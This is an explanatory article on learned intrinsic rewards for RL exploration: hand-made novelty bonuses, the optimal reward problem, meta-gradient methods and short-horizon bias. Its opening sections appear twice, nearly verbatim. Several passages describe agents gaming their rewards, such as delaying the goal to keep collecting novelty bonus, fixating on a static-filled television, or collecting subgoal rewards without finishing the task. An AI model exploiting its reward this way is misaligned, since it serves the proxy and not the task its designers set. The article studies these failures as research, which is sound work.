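# Learned intrinsic rewards for exploration in reinforcement learning: what they encode, how to check it, and whether it transfers

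## What is a learned intrinsic reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal, the reward. A person usually sets the task by writing the reward, such as a point for winning a game or reaching a door. Since at least 2009, researchers in a small line of work have also used computers to find rewards. An outer process trains many agents from scratch and adjusts an extra reward function until agents that learn from it do better at the original task. This extra function is called a learned intrinsic reward. It might, for example, guide exploration, meaning how an agent tries things whose value it doesn't yet know and when it stops.

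### An agent, four rooms and a hidden goal

The small grid world in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) is useful for introducing the vocabulary. It has four rooms, and the agent can move up, down, left or right. One cell, the goal, gives a reward, but the agent can't see which cell it is. Each attempt, or episode, starts in the centre of the top-left room and ends when the agent reaches the goal or has taken 100 steps. An agent's lifetime is 200 episodes, and the goal stays in the same cell throughout. The next agent starts with a new random policy, in a world with the goal somewhere else.

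The policy is the agent's rule for choosing moves. For each state (here, roughly, the agent's position in the grid) it gives a probability to each action, and learning consists of changing those probabilities. What the agent learns to make large is the return, a sum of rewards in which later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return of one episode is

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

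These agents used a discount factor γ of 0.9. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, then reaching it on step 10 gives a return of about 0.39 and reaching it on step 30 gives about 0.05, so the discount favours short routes. The lifetime return is the same kind of discounted sum, taken over all 200 episodes.

Until the agent first reaches the goal, every episode returns zero, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Random moves may reach the goal in a world this small. In larger worlds, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, expect random moves to fail for all but the simplest tasks. The agent therefore needs to explore, which here means going to places it hasn't been.

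Now suppose the agent stumbles on the goal in episode 12. It can then exploit what it knows, by walking as directly as possible to that cell in each of the remaining 188 episodes, or keep exploring. Searching the other rooms gains nothing if the world has only one goal, but if some worlds held a second, larger reward, the agent could lose a lot by stopping its search in episode 12. The right amount of exploration depends on what kinds of world the agent is likely to be in, which an agent that starts from scratch can't know.

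The reward at the goal is the extrinsic reward, which defines the task. An intrinsic reward is any additional signal given to the agent to help it learn. The agent may train on the intrinsic reward alone or on a mixture of the two, but the experimenter judges the agent only by the extrinsic reward.

### Bonuses that people design by hand

Researchers have mostly designed intrinsic rewards by hand, and many of the best-known are exploration bonuses, which reward novelty. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) gives the usual formula, in which the total reward is the extrinsic reward plus β times the intrinsic reward, and the designer chooses the weight β.

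The simplest bonus is based on visit counts. The agent receives 1/√N when it enters a state, where N is the number of times it has been there, so the bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Kayal and colleagues compared four intrinsic rewards on MiniGrid, a collection of small grid-world tasks. The count-based bonus explored best when the agent received a compact encoding of the grid, but did much worse when the agent received images.

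Pathak and colleagues built the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which rewards the agent for surprise. One network learns to infer which action the agent took between two successive observations. Its features tend to leave out things that neither affect the agent nor are affected by it, such as leaves moving in a breeze. A second network predicts the features of the next observation, and its squared error is the bonus.

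*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method called RND that needs less computation. It freezes a neural network with random weights and trains a second network to copy its output on the observations the agent has met. The bonus is the size of the copying error, which is large when the agent has seen few similar observations. Because the frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, RND avoids a known problem in which an agent rewarded for failing to predict the next frame stays in front of a television showing static.

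Suppose the agent in the four rooms has found the goal in episode 12 but has not yet visited the bottom-right room. Its first step into any cell of that room still earns a count bonus of 1, as it would have in episode 2. The ICM predictor has never trained on moves made there, nor the RND copy on observations from there, so both errors are likely to be high as well. None of the three formulas has an input for whether the agent has found the goal. The bonus along the known route, however, shrinks with every repetition. Reaching the goal also ends the episode, so the agent can't collect any more bonus before step 100. If its rewards are summed separately for each episode, it therefore has a reason to delay reaching the goal.

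Zheng and colleagues saw count and ICM bonuses interfere with exploitation in this world. Burda and colleagues saw a purer case in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, where they trained agents on the RND bonus alone. The agents explored well, consistently finding more than half of the rooms and reaching 21 in one run. But they scored best while they were still interacting with the game's objects. Once those interactions became repetitive, the agents had no incentive to continue them, so their scores didn't stay high.

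These bonuses do fade. 1/√N shrinks, and the RND copy improves until little error remains to reward. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes the disappearance of RND's bonus as one of the method's two serious drawbacks. Because the bonuses fade, the agent in the four rooms would probably settle on the goal eventually. But they fade with experience whether or not the agent has found the goal, and a lifetime here lasts at most 20,000 steps.

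Hand-designed bonuses are still in use. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) train agents on many tasks so that they adapt quickly to new ones. For exploration, they add a prediction error to one of two existing bonuses, Never Give Up or E3B. They chose these because they decay within each short series of attempts at a task, whereas a bonus like RND decays over the whole of training. They also vary the weight on the bonus during training so that a person can set the balance between exploring and exploiting at test time. That person therefore has to decide when the agent should stop exploring.

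### The optimal reward problem

Instead of guessing a good bonus, one can search for one. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, framed this in evolutionary terms. Animals find food, sex and play rewarding because creatures with such rewards left more offspring, so a reward function is something that selection can shape. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the idea down as

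$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r), E \rangle} \left[ F(h) \right]$$

In the formula, a learner A receives a candidate reward r and spends its lifetime in an environment E drawn from a distribution P, which produces a history h. A fitness function F scores that history. The formula selects the candidate with the highest average score over many environments. Fitness here plays the role of the extrinsic reward summed over a lifetime.

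The set of candidates R_A has to include the task's own reward, so the best candidate, r*, can never score below it in expectation. It's less obvious that r* should score higher. r* is also chosen for this learner and this distribution of environments, and may not stay best if either one changes.

The gap is very large in the 2010 paper's foraging experiment. The agent moves around a 3-by-3 grid made of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can see the worm only when standing on it. It lives for 10,000 steps, and its fitness is the number of worms it eats. The agent learns a model of the world as it acts and always takes the action that is best according to the model. But the model assumes that the current observation contains all the relevant information, so it can't keep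 track of which corridors the agent has just checked.

Singh and colleagues searched over rewards with two components, one for having just eaten and one for taking an action that the agent hasn't recently taken in its current state. They averaged results over 200 sampled environments.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task's own reward | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
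| No reward (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating worms eats about one in its lifetime, far fewer than an agent moving at random. Its faulty model predicts food where the agent found food before, and the agent gets stuck acting on that prediction. The best reward weights the second ingredient heavily, which keeps the agent moving through the corridors in a roughly systematic search. The reward also needs the eating term, because without it the agent would have no reason to eat a worm it was standing on.

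The best reward for a limited agent can differ from the task's own reward because the extra term makes up for something the learner lacks. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that for an agent that fully understood how the world works, maximising descendants would beat any utility function that also puts weight on eating and sex. The intermediate rewards help only because the agent lacks that understanding. Potential-based shaping, a milder kind of added reward, speeds up learning without changing which policies are optimal. It couldn't have helped the forager, because the policy that is optimal under the forager's own model is the one that gets it stuck.

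In the foraging experiment, the experimenters supplied recency as a reward ingredient on the intuition that systematic exploration would help, and the search then found how much weight to give it. The paper describes an exploration reward as emerging from the search, but I would not read the result as a discovery of curiosity.

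## What is a learned intrinsic reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal, the reward. A person usually writes the reward to set the task, for example by giving a point for winning a game or reaching a door. Since at least 2009, a small line of research has used computers to find rewards too. An outer process trains many agents from scratch and adjusts an extra reward function until agents that learn from it do better at the original task. That extra function is a learned intrinsic reward. Among other things, it might guide exploration, meaning how an agent tries things whose value it doesn't yet know, and when it stops.

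### An agent, four rooms and a hidden goal

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained agents in a small grid world with four rooms. The agent can move up, down, left or right. One cell, the goal, gives a reward, but the agent can't see which cell it is. Each attempt, or episode, starts in the centre of the top-left room and ends when the agent reaches the goal or has taken 100 steps. An agent's lifetime is 200 episodes, and the goal stays in the same place throughout. The next agent starts with a new random policy, in a world with the goal somewhere else.

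The policy is the agent's rule for choosing moves. For each state (here, roughly, the agent's position in the grid) it gives a probability to each action, and learning consists of changing those probabilities. What the agent learns to make large is the return, a sum of rewards in which later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return of one episode is

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

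If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the value these agents used, then reaching it on step 10 gives a return of about 0.39 and reaching it on step 30 gives about 0.05, so the discount favours short routes. The lifetime return extends the same kind of discounted sum across all 200 episodes.

Every episode returns zero until the agent first succeeds, so until then it has almost nothing to learn from. Random moves may reach the goal in a world this small, but Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues expect them to fail in all but the simplest tasks (*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, 2017). The agent therefore needs to explore, which here means visiting places it hasn't been.

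Now suppose the agent happens to find the goal in episode 12. It can either exploit what it knows, by walking straight to that cell in each of the remaining 188 episodes, or keep exploring. If the world has only one goal, searching the other rooms earns nothing. But if some worlds held a second, larger reward, an agent that stopped exploring in episode 12 could miss it. The right amount of exploration depends on what kinds of world the agent is likely to be in, and an agent that starts from scratch can't know that.

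The reward at the goal is the extrinsic reward, which defines the task. An intrinsic reward is any additional signal given to the agent to help it learn. The agent may train on the intrinsic reward alone or on a mixture of the two, but the experimenter evaluates it only on the extrinsic reward.

### Bonuses that people design by hand

Researchers have mostly designed intrinsic rewards by hand, and many of the best-known ones are exploration bonuses, which reward novelty. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) gives the usual formula, in which the total reward is the extrinsic reward plus β times the intrinsic reward, and the designer chooses the weight β.

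The simplest bonus is based on visit counts. The agent receives 1/√N when it enters a state, where N is the number of times it has been there, so the first visit gives a bonus of 1 and the hundredth gives 0.1. Kayal and colleagues compared four intrinsic rewards on MiniGrid, a collection of small grid-world tasks. The count-based bonus led to the best exploration when the agent received a compact encoding of the grid, but it did much worse when the agent received images.

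Pathak and colleagues built the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which rewards an agent for reaching observations it predicts poorly. One network learns to infer which action the agent took between two successive observations. The features it learns tend to leave out anything that neither responds to the agent nor affects it, such as leaves moving in a breeze. A second network predicts those features for the next observation, and its squared error is the intrinsic reward.

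*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method that needs less computation, known as RND. A neural network with random weights is frozen, and a second network is trained to copy its output on the observations the agent has met. The second network's error is the bonus, and it is large for observations unlike those the agent has seen before. Because the frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, RND avoids a known problem in which an agent rewarded for failing to predict the next frame keeps watching a television showing static.

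In the four-rooms example, the agent found the goal in episode 12 but has not yet entered the bottom-right room. Its first step into any cell of that room earns a count bonus of 1, the same as in episode 2. The ICM predictor has never trained on moves made there, and the RND copy has never trained on observations from there, so both errors are likely to be high as well. None of the three formulas takes into account whether the agent has found the goal. Meanwhile, the bonus along the known route shrinks with every repetition. Reaching the goal also ends the episode, so the agent can't collect more bonus in the steps left before step 100. An agent that sums its rewards within each episode therefore has a reason to delay reaching the goal.

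Zheng and colleagues found that count and ICM bonuses interfered with exploitation in this world. Burda and colleagues saw a purer case in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, where they trained agents on the RND bonus alone. The agents explored well, consistently finding more than half of the rooms and reaching 21 in one run. But they scored best while they were still interacting with the game's objects. Once those interactions became repetitive, the agents had no incentive to continue them, so their scores fell.

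These bonuses do fade, because 1/√N shrinks and the RND copy improves until there is little error left to reward. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes this disappearance as one of RND's two serious drawbacks. The agent in the four rooms would therefore probably settle on the goal eventually. But the bonus fades with experience whether or not the agent has found the goal, and a lifetime here lasts at most 20,000 steps.

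Hand-designed bonuses are still in use. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) train agents on many tasks so that they adapt quickly to new ones. To encourage exploration, they add a prediction error to one of two off-the-shelf bonuses, Never Give Up or E3B. They chose bonuses that decay within each short series of attempts at a task, rather than over the whole of training as RND does. They also vary the weight on the bonus during training, so that at test time a person can set the agent anywhere between exploring and exploiting and decide when it should stop exploring.

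### The optimal reward problem

Instead of guessing a good bonus, one can search for one. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, framed this in evolutionary terms. On their account exploration and play are rewarding to animals because they contributed to reproductive success, so a reward function is something that selection can shape. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the idea down as

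$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r), E \rangle} \left[ F(h) \right]$$

The formula selects the candidate reward with the highest average fitness over many environments. For each candidate r, the learner A uses r for one lifetime in an environment E sampled from a distribution P, which produces a history h. A fitness function F then scores h. Fitness here serves the same purpose as the extrinsic reward summed over a lifetime.

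The set of candidates R_A has to include the task's own reward, so the best candidate, r*, can never score below it in expectation. It is less obvious that r* should score higher. The definition also picks r* for a particular learner and distribution of environments, so r* may not stay best if either changes.

The gap is very large in the 2010 paper's foraging experiment. The world is a 3-by-3 grid made of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can see the worm only when standing on it. It lives for 10,000 steps, and its fitness is the number of worms it eats. It builds a model of the world as it goes and always takes the action that looks best under that model. But the model treats the current observation as if it contained everything relevant, so it can't represent that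 the agent checked a corridor a moment ago and found it empty.

Singh and colleagues searched over reward functions with two terms. One rewards the agent for having just eaten, and the other rewards it for taking an action it hasn't recently taken in its current state. The researchers averaged their results over 200 sampled environments.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Mean worms eaten |
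| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task's own reward | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating eats about one worm in its lifetime, far fewer than an agent that moves at random. The faulty model predicts food where the agent found food before, and the agent gets stuck acting on that prediction. The best reward puts a heavy weight on the recency term, which keeps the agent searching the corridors systematically. It also needs the eating term, because without it the agent would have no reason to eat a worm it was standing on.

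The best reward for a limited agent can differ from the task's own reward because the extra term makes up for something the agent lacks. Singh and colleagues quote Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that for an agent that fully understood how the world works, maximising descendants would be better than any utility function that also put weight on eating and sex. The intermediate rewards help only because the agent lacks that understanding. Potential-based shaping, a milder kind of added reward, can speed up learning without changing which policies are optimal. It could not have got the forager unstuck, because the forager gets stuck by following the policy that is optimal under its own model.

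The paper describes the exploration reward as emerging from the search, which slightly overstates the search's role. The experimenters supplied the recency component because they had an intuition that systematic exploration would help, and the search then found how much weight to give it.

A short life also limits an agent. In a 2009 experiment, Singh and colleagues put food in one corner of a 6-by-6 grid and water in another. Fitness went up by one for every step on which the agent wasn't hungry. Drinking didn't raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Of the 3,240 rewards they tried, every one that beat the best purely food-based reward also penalised thirst. Fitness depended heavily on the size of the penalty, peaking at 0.04, and some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agents avoided thirst but ate too little.

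Their other grid held two boxes with food inside, and in one version the food appeared only after step 10,000 of 20,000. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards penalized a hungry agent slightly less next to a half-open box (−0.01) than elsewhere (−0.05). Agents with that reward learned to open boxes before there was any food and could eat as soon as it appeared, while agents with a food-based reward only started learning about boxes then. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a plain reward for eating would lead to the best policy anyway, given enough time, a stationary world and a suitable learner. They had open boxes close with probability 0.1 at each step so that running between the two boxes would beat waiting at one, and agents with the best reward did run between them. The best reward might well have been different with another probability.

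### What to seek and how to act

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook advises that a reward should convey what the designer wants done, not how to do it, because agents can learn to collect rewards for subgoals without ever reaching the goal. Singh and colleagues accept this caution for rewards written by hand, but argue that an extensive search can find rewards that contain prior knowledge and still serve the ultimate goal.

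Zheng and colleagues distinguish knowledge of how to act, which a policy holds, from knowledge of what to seek, which a reward holds. For example, a policy might encode that the agent should press left in one cell, while a reward might encode that another cell is worth reaching. An agent that inherits a good policy behaves well from its first step, whereas an agent that inherits a good reward starts out moving at random and improves only as it learns. But if the controls change so that "left" moves the agent right, the inherited policy sends the agent the wrong way. The inherited reward still favors the same cells, and a new agent can learn to reach them with the new controls. Zheng and colleagues report similar results in small grid worlds, but they do not claim that rewards are a better place for knowledge in general.

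The distinction between the two isn't perfectly clean. The forager's reward for actions it hasn't taken recently specifies how to search rather than where to go, and it is still a reward. But there does seem to be a division of labour. In the world with the boxes, the reward encoded what was true in every environment, that food comes from opening boxes, and each agent had to learn where its own two boxes were.

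Everything a learned reward contains is there because it was useful across the training environments. Suppose the outer process runs over many lifetimes in the four rooms and produces a reward that encourages visiting new cells until the agent finds the goal, and afterwards encourages only returning to it. Zheng and colleagues got roughly this result, using gradients through the agent's own learning instead of exhaustive search. Such a reward could be described as "explore while you don't know where the payoff is, then exploit" or as "these rooms contain exactly one goal". Both descriptions fit every lifetime in training, and they can be told apart only in a different world, such as one with a second, larger prize in the last room. Is a learned intrinsic reward a general rule about when to explore and when to stop, or a summary of the tasks it came from?

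## How is an intrinsic reward learned?

Singh and colleagues found their best rewards by testing thousands of candidates one by one, which is practical only when a reward has a few numbers to set. A neural network has thousands, so the methods below estimate, for every weight in the reward function, whether raising it slightly would make an agent earn more extrinsic reward, and then adjust all the weights together. This is hard to estimate because an intrinsic reward affects the extrinsic return only indirectly, by changing what the agent learns and therefore what it does. Most methods trace only a short stretch of this process, so they can miss the benefits of exploration, which usually come late.

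### The two loops

Zheng and colleagues, whose four rooms were the example above, train a reward network as follows. Its weights are η (eta), and the weights of the agent's policy are θ (theta).

1. Draw a task at random, such as a position for the goal, and create an agent with a random policy.
2. Let the agent act for a few steps. The reward network gives it an intrinsic reward for each step.
3. Adjust θ so that the agent will collect more intrinsic reward.
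4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, then estimate how the agent's extrinsic return depends on η, and adjust η to increase it.
5. Carry on until the agent's lifetime ends. Then discard the agent, keep η and go back to step 1.

Steps 2 and 3 are the inner loop, and the other steps are the outer loop. In this method, the agent never trains on the extrinsic reward. The reward network takes that reward as an input, and the outer loop uses it to evaluate η.

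The outer loop tries to increase the lifetime objective

$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0 \sim \Theta,\; \mathcal{T} \sim p(\mathcal{T})}\; \mathbb{E}_{h}\left[ G^{\text{life}} \right], \qquad G^{\text{life}} = \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t+1}$$

Here θ₀ is the agent's starting policy, drawn from a distribution Θ of random policies, and 𝒯 is a task drawn from the task distribution p(𝒯). The history h contains everything that happens in the lifetime, L is the lifetime's length in steps, and r is the extrinsic reward. This is the optimal reward problem again, but the search is over network weights instead of a list of candidate rewards.

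The inner loop uses policy gradient, a standard learning method:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\, G^{\text{in}}_t\, \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad G^{\text{in}}_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \bar\gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_\eta(h_{k+1})$$

Here π is the policy, and its gradient term is the direction in which to move θ to make the chosen action a more likely in state s. The size of the move depends on the step size α and on the intrinsic return from the action to the end of the episode, discounted by a factor γ̄. A positive return makes the action more likely next time, and a negative one less likely. The intrinsic reward r_η depends on the history so far, h, not only on the current state.

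The outer loop then needs the gradient of J with respect to η, the meta-gradient. By the chain rule it is

$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, G^{\text{life}}_t \;\, \nabla_{\theta_t} \log \pi_{\theta_t}(a_t \mid s_t) \;\, \nabla_\eta \theta_t \,\right]$$

The last factor in the formula measures how a small change in η during the earlier updates would change the policy weights at step t. The middle factor measures how those weights affect the probability of the action the agent took. The first factor is the extrinsic return from step t to the end of the lifetime, which serves as a measure of how good the action turned out to be. The environment's response to an action doesn't depend on η, so the formula has no term for it and the method doesn't need a model of the environment.

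The last factor takes the most computation. Each policy update starts from the weights the previous update produced, so an exact calculation has to work backwards through all the updates, using second derivatives of the policy.

### Two actions and one update

Suppose an agent chooses once between action 1, with an extrinsic reward of 1, and action 2, with an extrinsic reward of 0. Its policy has a single weight θ and picks action 1 with probability p = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The weight starts at 0, so p starts at 0.5. The reward function consists of the intrinsic rewards x₁ and x₂ for the two actions, which both start at 0. The inner step size is 1.

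The agent's expected intrinsic reward is p·x₁ + (1 − p)·x₂. Its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(x₁ − x₂), which at p = 0.5 is 0.25(x₁ − x₂). The inner update is therefore

$$\theta' = 0 + 1 \times 0.25\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

Only action 1 pays, so the expected extrinsic reward after the update is sigmoid(θ′). The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_1} = \frac{\partial\, \text{sigmoid}(\theta')}{\partial \theta'} \times \frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial x_1} = 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$$

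The gradient is positive because a higher intrinsic reward for action 1 makes the agent choose action 1 more often, and action 1 gives the extrinsic reward. For x₂ the gradient is −0.0625. If action 2 gave the extrinsic reward instead, both signs would flip.

The gradient is small because x₁ affects the extrinsic reward in two steps, each of which shrinks the effect. An intrinsic reward of 1 moves θ by only 0.25, and near θ = 0 the probability of picking action 1 moves by only a quarter as much as θ. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 would therefore raise that probability from 0.5 to about 0.56. A sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25, so with this step size the gradient can't exceed 0.0625. It can be much smaller if the agent already strongly prefers one action. At a probability of 0.95, for example, both slopes would be 0.0475 and the gradient about 0.002. The outer loop therefore gets very little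 information about the rewards it gives to an agent whose policy has almost settled, and training may have had little influence on some of the values that a reward network produces late in a lifetime.

The inner step size matters when interpreting a learned reward, because the reward's size partly reflects how fast the agents learned during training. With an inner step size of 0.1 instead of 1, x₁ would have to be 10 to move the policy as far as x₁ = 1 does here.

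A real agent also can't compute these averages, because it picks one action, updates its policy and picks again. The value of x₁ has an effect only if the agent happens to pick action 1 the first time, and the extrinsic reward arrives only if it picks action 1 the second time. The estimated gradient is 0.25 in a quarter of runs and 0 in the others. Its average is correct, but its standard deviation is about 0.11, nearly twice the gradient itself. To reduce this noise, Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and averaged their gradients, which would lower the standard deviation in the example to about 0.014.

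### One agent, one task

The earliest gradient method of this kind, PGRD (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*), was designed for an agent that plans instead of learning a policy. At each step, the agent looks a fixed number of steps ahead in a model of the world, adds up the reward it expects, and favours the actions with the highest totals. The planner turns any reward into behaviour, so the reward's weights work like the weights of a policy. PGRD multiplies the gradient of the designer's return with respect to the policy by the gradient of the policy with respect to the reward weights. Computing the second gradient is so similar to planning that the agent can do both at once. PGRD's estimate gives less weight to older actions, and it is close to the true gradient only if that weight falls slowly.

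The PGRD reward is a weighted sum of named features, so it is easy to inspect. One version for the foraging world with the worms has only four weights to read, one for each of these features: the task's own reward, a constant, how long ago the agent was last in this location, and how long ago it last took this action there.

Another version of the reward has a separate weight for every pair of observation and action. Sorg and colleagues proved that with such a reward a planner can produce any policy, however bad its model is. They tested this with agents whose model left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, but the agents eventually reached the best possible return at every planning depth they tested. The reward made up for the errors in the model, so a reward with enough weights can hold detailed instructions on how to act.

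*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the approach to agents that learn, two years before the four-rooms work. In its method, LIRPG, the agent trains on the extrinsic reward plus a weighted intrinsic reward, which a network computes from the state and action. After each policy update, LIRPG adjusts the reward network by applying the chain rule to that one update, as in the two-action example. The extrinsic part of the agent's reward drops out of the calculation because it doesn't depend on η.

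Strictly, this needs fresh experience from the new policy after each update. To save data, LIRPG reuses the episode that produced the update and weights each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The weighting corrects for the change of policy but not for using the same sample twice. In the two-action example, with one sampled action per update, the estimate for x₁ would be 0.25 half the time and would average 0.125, double the correct value, because the same sampled action enters both factors. The error shrinks as the batch grows, and a batch of 32 would overstate the gradient in this example by only about 3%. LIRPG used batches of 80 steps in Atari games and 32 in simulated robots. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same one-step chain rule to train a coefficient in an agent's loss function, and avoids this error by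 scoring each update on a separate batch.

LIRPG's more serious limitation is its short horizon. The reward network and the policy start from random weights and change together on one task, and the outer loop evaluates the reward by the return of an episode after a single update. A reward that makes the agent explore now to benefit later episodes therefore gets no credit. In the Atari games, the reward network's input covers only the last 16 frames of play, so the reward can't depend on anything earlier. Because the network can't record which places the agent visited in earlier episodes, LIRPG couldn't learn to reward visits to new places until the agent finds a goal and then stop rewarding them.

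Zheng, Oh and Singh compared an agent using LIRPG with an otherwise identical agent on 15 Atari games. The LIRPG agent did better on all of them, by more than ten percent on nine. For each game, they tried 24 combinations of two settings and reported the best one, while the comparison agent kept its default settings, so the margins are probably somewhat inflated. In five simulated robot tasks, where they delivered the extrinsic reward only every 20 steps, LIRPG improved performance on four and worsened it on one. When they removed the extrinsic reward from the agent's training signal, the agents did about as well in three of the five tasks, so the learned reward must have contained much of the information in the task's own reward.

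To see what the network had learned, they also froze the reward network and policy from a good run of each game, played 100,000 steps and recorded the intrinsic reward for each action. The reward for most actions varied a lot from step to step, which rules out a fixed preference for certain buttons. The agent also chose actions with a higher average reward more often. This is little evidence of what the reward encodes, because the policy had trained on that reward and would be expected to follow it.

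Stadie, Zhang and Ba (2020) treat the two loops as one optimization problem inside another in *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*. They compare this to hyperparameter tuning, with the intrinsic return in place of the training loss and the extrinsic return in place of the validation loss. They derive the gradient through many policy updates and show that LIRPG is the special case with one update.

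Stadie and colleagues avoid differentiating through the learning process. Their policy network takes the weights in the last layer of the reward network as an extra input, and the outer gradient flows through this direct connection. They add random noise to those weights during training so that the policy learns to respond to slightly different reward functions. On simulated robot tasks with frequent rewards, their agents finished ahead of both LIRPG and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, although in several tasks they were behind for the first half of training. In an ablation on one robot, the gradient through the direct connection did better than the full gradient, which takes more compute.

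This design makes the reward hard to interpret because the same weights compute the reward and steer the policy. Unless the policy has learned how to change when the reward changes, the outer loop will adjust those weights as if they were ordinary policy weights, and the resulting rewards may not show what the agent is being steered towards. Stadie and colleagues also penalize any gap between the intrinsic and extrinsic returns over each stretch of experience, which pulls the learned reward towards the task's own. Grigsby and colleagues, too, let the policy respond to their hand-designed bonus before any learning, by giving it the bonus's current value as an input.

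Some outer objectives also don't measure whether a reward helps the agent explore. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) optimizes the reward's parameters in the outer problem, but evaluates them at an optimal solution of the inner problem, as if the agent had finished learning. A bonus that only helps the agent learn faster therefore doesn't improve this objective.

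### Many lifetimes, five updates at a time

A reward can guide exploration across episodes only if it depends on what happened in earlier episodes and the outer loop evaluates it over more than one episode. The 2020 method of Zheng and colleagues meets both conditions. Its reward network is an LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a memory, a set of numbers it updates at every step. The network receives the states, actions, extrinsic rewards and episode endings throughout the agent's lifetime, and its memory carries over from one episode to the next. The policy has no such memory, so earlier episodes affect it only through changes to its weights.

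A lifetime in the four rooms can include up to 2,500 policy updates, but Zheng and colleagues truncated the meta-gradient, tracing the effect of the reward through only 5 updates at a time. They used the same number in three other grid worlds. Random ABC has three objects whose values vary between lifetimes, Key-Box adds a key that the agent needs to open boxes, and in Non-stationary ABC two of the objects swap values during the lifetime.

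| World | Longest possible lifetime (steps) | Steps per policy update | Steps in five updates | Share of lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four rooms | 20,000 | 8 | 40 | 0.2% |
| Random ABC | 500 | 4 | 20 | 4% |
| Key-Box | 500,000 | 16 | 80 | 0.016% |
| Non-stationary ABC | 10,000 | 4 | 20 | 0.2% |

Suppose the intrinsic reward makes an agent walk into the bottom-right room, where it finds the goal. The walk fits inside the 40-step window, but most of the benefit comes later, when the agent returns to the goal in episode after episode. To count that benefit, Zheng and colleagues train another recurrent network, the lifetime value function V, which predicts how much extrinsic return the agent has still to come, given its history. They then replace the true lifetime return with

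$$G^{\text{life}}_t \approx \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1} + \gamma^n V(h_{t+n})$$

which is the reward from the next n steps plus the predicted remainder. If V has learned that agents do well once they have found the goal, then the reward that led the agent there gets credit for it. When the researchers replaced the lifetime return with the return of a single episode, the learned rewards worked less well in the three worlds other than the four rooms.

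The value function can't fully make up for truncation. If an intrinsic reward changes the policy slowly, and the change affects only actions taken after the window ends, the reward gets no credit for those actions. The published code also treats the memory's contents at the start of each window as fixed, so the outer loop never directly credits storing something useful 100 steps earlier.

The outer discount factor of 0.99 per step shortens the horizon further. An extrinsic reward 100 steps away counts for 0.37 of its value, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 0.01. For an agent that hasn't found the goal in the four rooms, the "lifetime" return effectively covers only the next few episodes.

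The best direct evidence on how much a short horizon can distort an outer loop comes from work on learning rates rather than rewards. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) optimized learning rates for their results over a short stretch of training. Even with moderately long horizons, the resulting rates did far worse than a hand-tuned fixed rate and sometimes made learning extremely slow. The paper predicts that any outer objective without a correction for this bias will probably fail in runs much longer than those it was trained on.

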